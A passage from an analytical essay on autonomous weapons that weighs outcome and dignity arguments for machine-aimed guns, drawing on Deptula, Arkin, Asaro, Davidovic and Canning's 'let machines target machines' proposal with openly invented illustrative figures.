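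Deptula, a retired lieutenant general in the US Air Force, makes the outcome argument from experience with precision weapons. While he was enforcing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, Iraqi forces put air defence weapons next to sites that the laws of war protect. Deptula had pilots attack the weapons with guided bombs that contained no explosive, which could destroy a launcher by hitting it, without a blast that would damage the site next door. He expects autonomy to make such attacks more common, and contrasts them with the damage from "old-fashioned unguided artillery barrages".

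A machine-aimed gun falls between Deptula's two examples. Like the inert bomb, an ordinary bullet has no blast. But the bomb spared the neighbouring site because it was guided. Bullets aren't guided, so better aim alone can't give a burst the precision Deptula's argument relies on. The gun would usually do less harm than a barrage, but in a town it might well do more than a small guided rocket.

Deptula also claims that autonomous weapons aren't indiscriminate, because by definition they can select targets. This doesn't follow for a gun, which could correctly select one man in a crowd and still hit the people around him.

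The rest of the outcome argument doesn't depend on guidance. A computer won't empty a belt into a street out of fear, and it can stop after five rounds every time. Arkin's point about risk may matter more for a gun than for a missile, because getting close helps more with a gun. In the earlier example, halving the range and firing fewer rounds cut the bystander's risk from 30% to 0.3%. A soldier may not dare to wait until an armed man is that close, but a turret can, unless it is protecting people behind it.

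These benefits mostly come from letting a machine aim. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers at checkpoints open fire 100 times.

| | Wrong person targeted | Bystander hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers select and aim | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| The machine selects and aims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Soldiers select, the machine aims | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The machine does better than the soldiers by Arkin's standard, even though it picks the wrong person twice as often. But soldiers who pick the targets and let the machine aim do better than either the machine or the soldiers alone. Asaro similarly recommends that if a machine could tell civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, it should advise the soldier rather than replace the soldier's judgement.

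The moral arguments conflict only if the machine is also better than people at selecting targets. If it picked the wrong person once in 100 engagements, letting it work alone would harm three people instead of six. The outcome argument would then support removing the soldier from the decision, while the dignity argument would rule that out. Nobody has published results against people that show which set of figures is closer to the truth.

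### When a person in the loop makes things worse

Davidovic uses the outcome argument against human approval. If a weapon works better without a person in the loop, keeping one there for safety makes it less safe. The approval may also be an illusion, given how developers tune displays and how readily people defer to machines.

The argument that a machine works better is persuasive for Phalanx, because an operator who delays fire at a real missile endangers the whole crew, and a missile has no dignity to protect. It is less persuasive for a gun aimed at people, because it depends on somebody having measured the results.

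An illusory approval also doesn't show that the army should stop requiring approval. The army could give the operator more time, a wider view and fewer requests to approve, or it could decide not to use the gun there. Davidovic says that in some cases we should not use AI.

Human control also doesn't have to be the same for every target. Davidovic describes how the captain of a ship with the Aegis air defence system can choose a different level of autonomy for each kind of threat. The captain might let the system fire by itself at missiles from the open sea but require approval for anything that could be an airliner. A turret could work the same way, with one setting for drones and a stricter one for people.

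### Machines against machines, people against people

Canning, an American naval engineer, proposed a general rule of this kind in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006): "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". An armed robot could attack weapons by itself, but a person would have to control it whenever the target was human. A dial would switch it between the two modes. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) compared the proposal to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, which it judged too restrictive for war.

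Canning's motive was partly practical, because tying one operator to every armed robot makes large numbers of them slow and expensive. It was also moral, because an enemy could abandon the weapon and live. Canning cited Phalanx and Patriot as precedents, since they attack weapons or their launchers rather than the people operating them. The landmine debate was another parallel, because mines against people have caused far more outrage than mines against tanks.

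The rule avoids most of the dignity argument and works well for a gun that shoots at drones or missiles. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* takes a similar position, allowing full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack objects but not for lethal ones. Neither rule covers stray rounds, which may hit people on the ground under the drone.

Targeting weapons instead of people works badly when someone is holding the weapon, because aiming unguided rounds at the weapon is in practice aiming at the person. Say the hypothetical gun from the earlier examples fires from 200 metres at a rifle carried across a soldier's chest. If we treat the rifle as a disc 10 centimetres in radius and the soldier as one of 25 centimetres, each round has about a 12% chance of hitting the rifle and a 54% chance of hitting the soldier. Six rounds have roughly an even chance of hitting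 the rifle at least once, and more than a 99% chance of hitting the soldier at least once.

Canning acknowledged that people may die as a "secondary consequence", and quoted a US military lawyer who saw no legal difference between targeting an armed fighter and targeting the gun. The moral difference is also slight if the gunner knows that firing at the weapon will almost certainly kill the soldier holding it. The problem is less serious with crewed vehicles, because a crew can sometimes get out. Canning wanted robots to warn people that their weapons were targets and to try to drive the people away by non-lethal means before firing.

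Canning's slides also contain an exception that could undo the rule. Under this exception, if somebody shoots at the robot, hostile intent is "already established" and the robot may "kill the source". On a street, the source is usually a person with a rifle, perhaps at a window with a family in the next room. A robot with nobody inside can wait for a person to look before it fires back.
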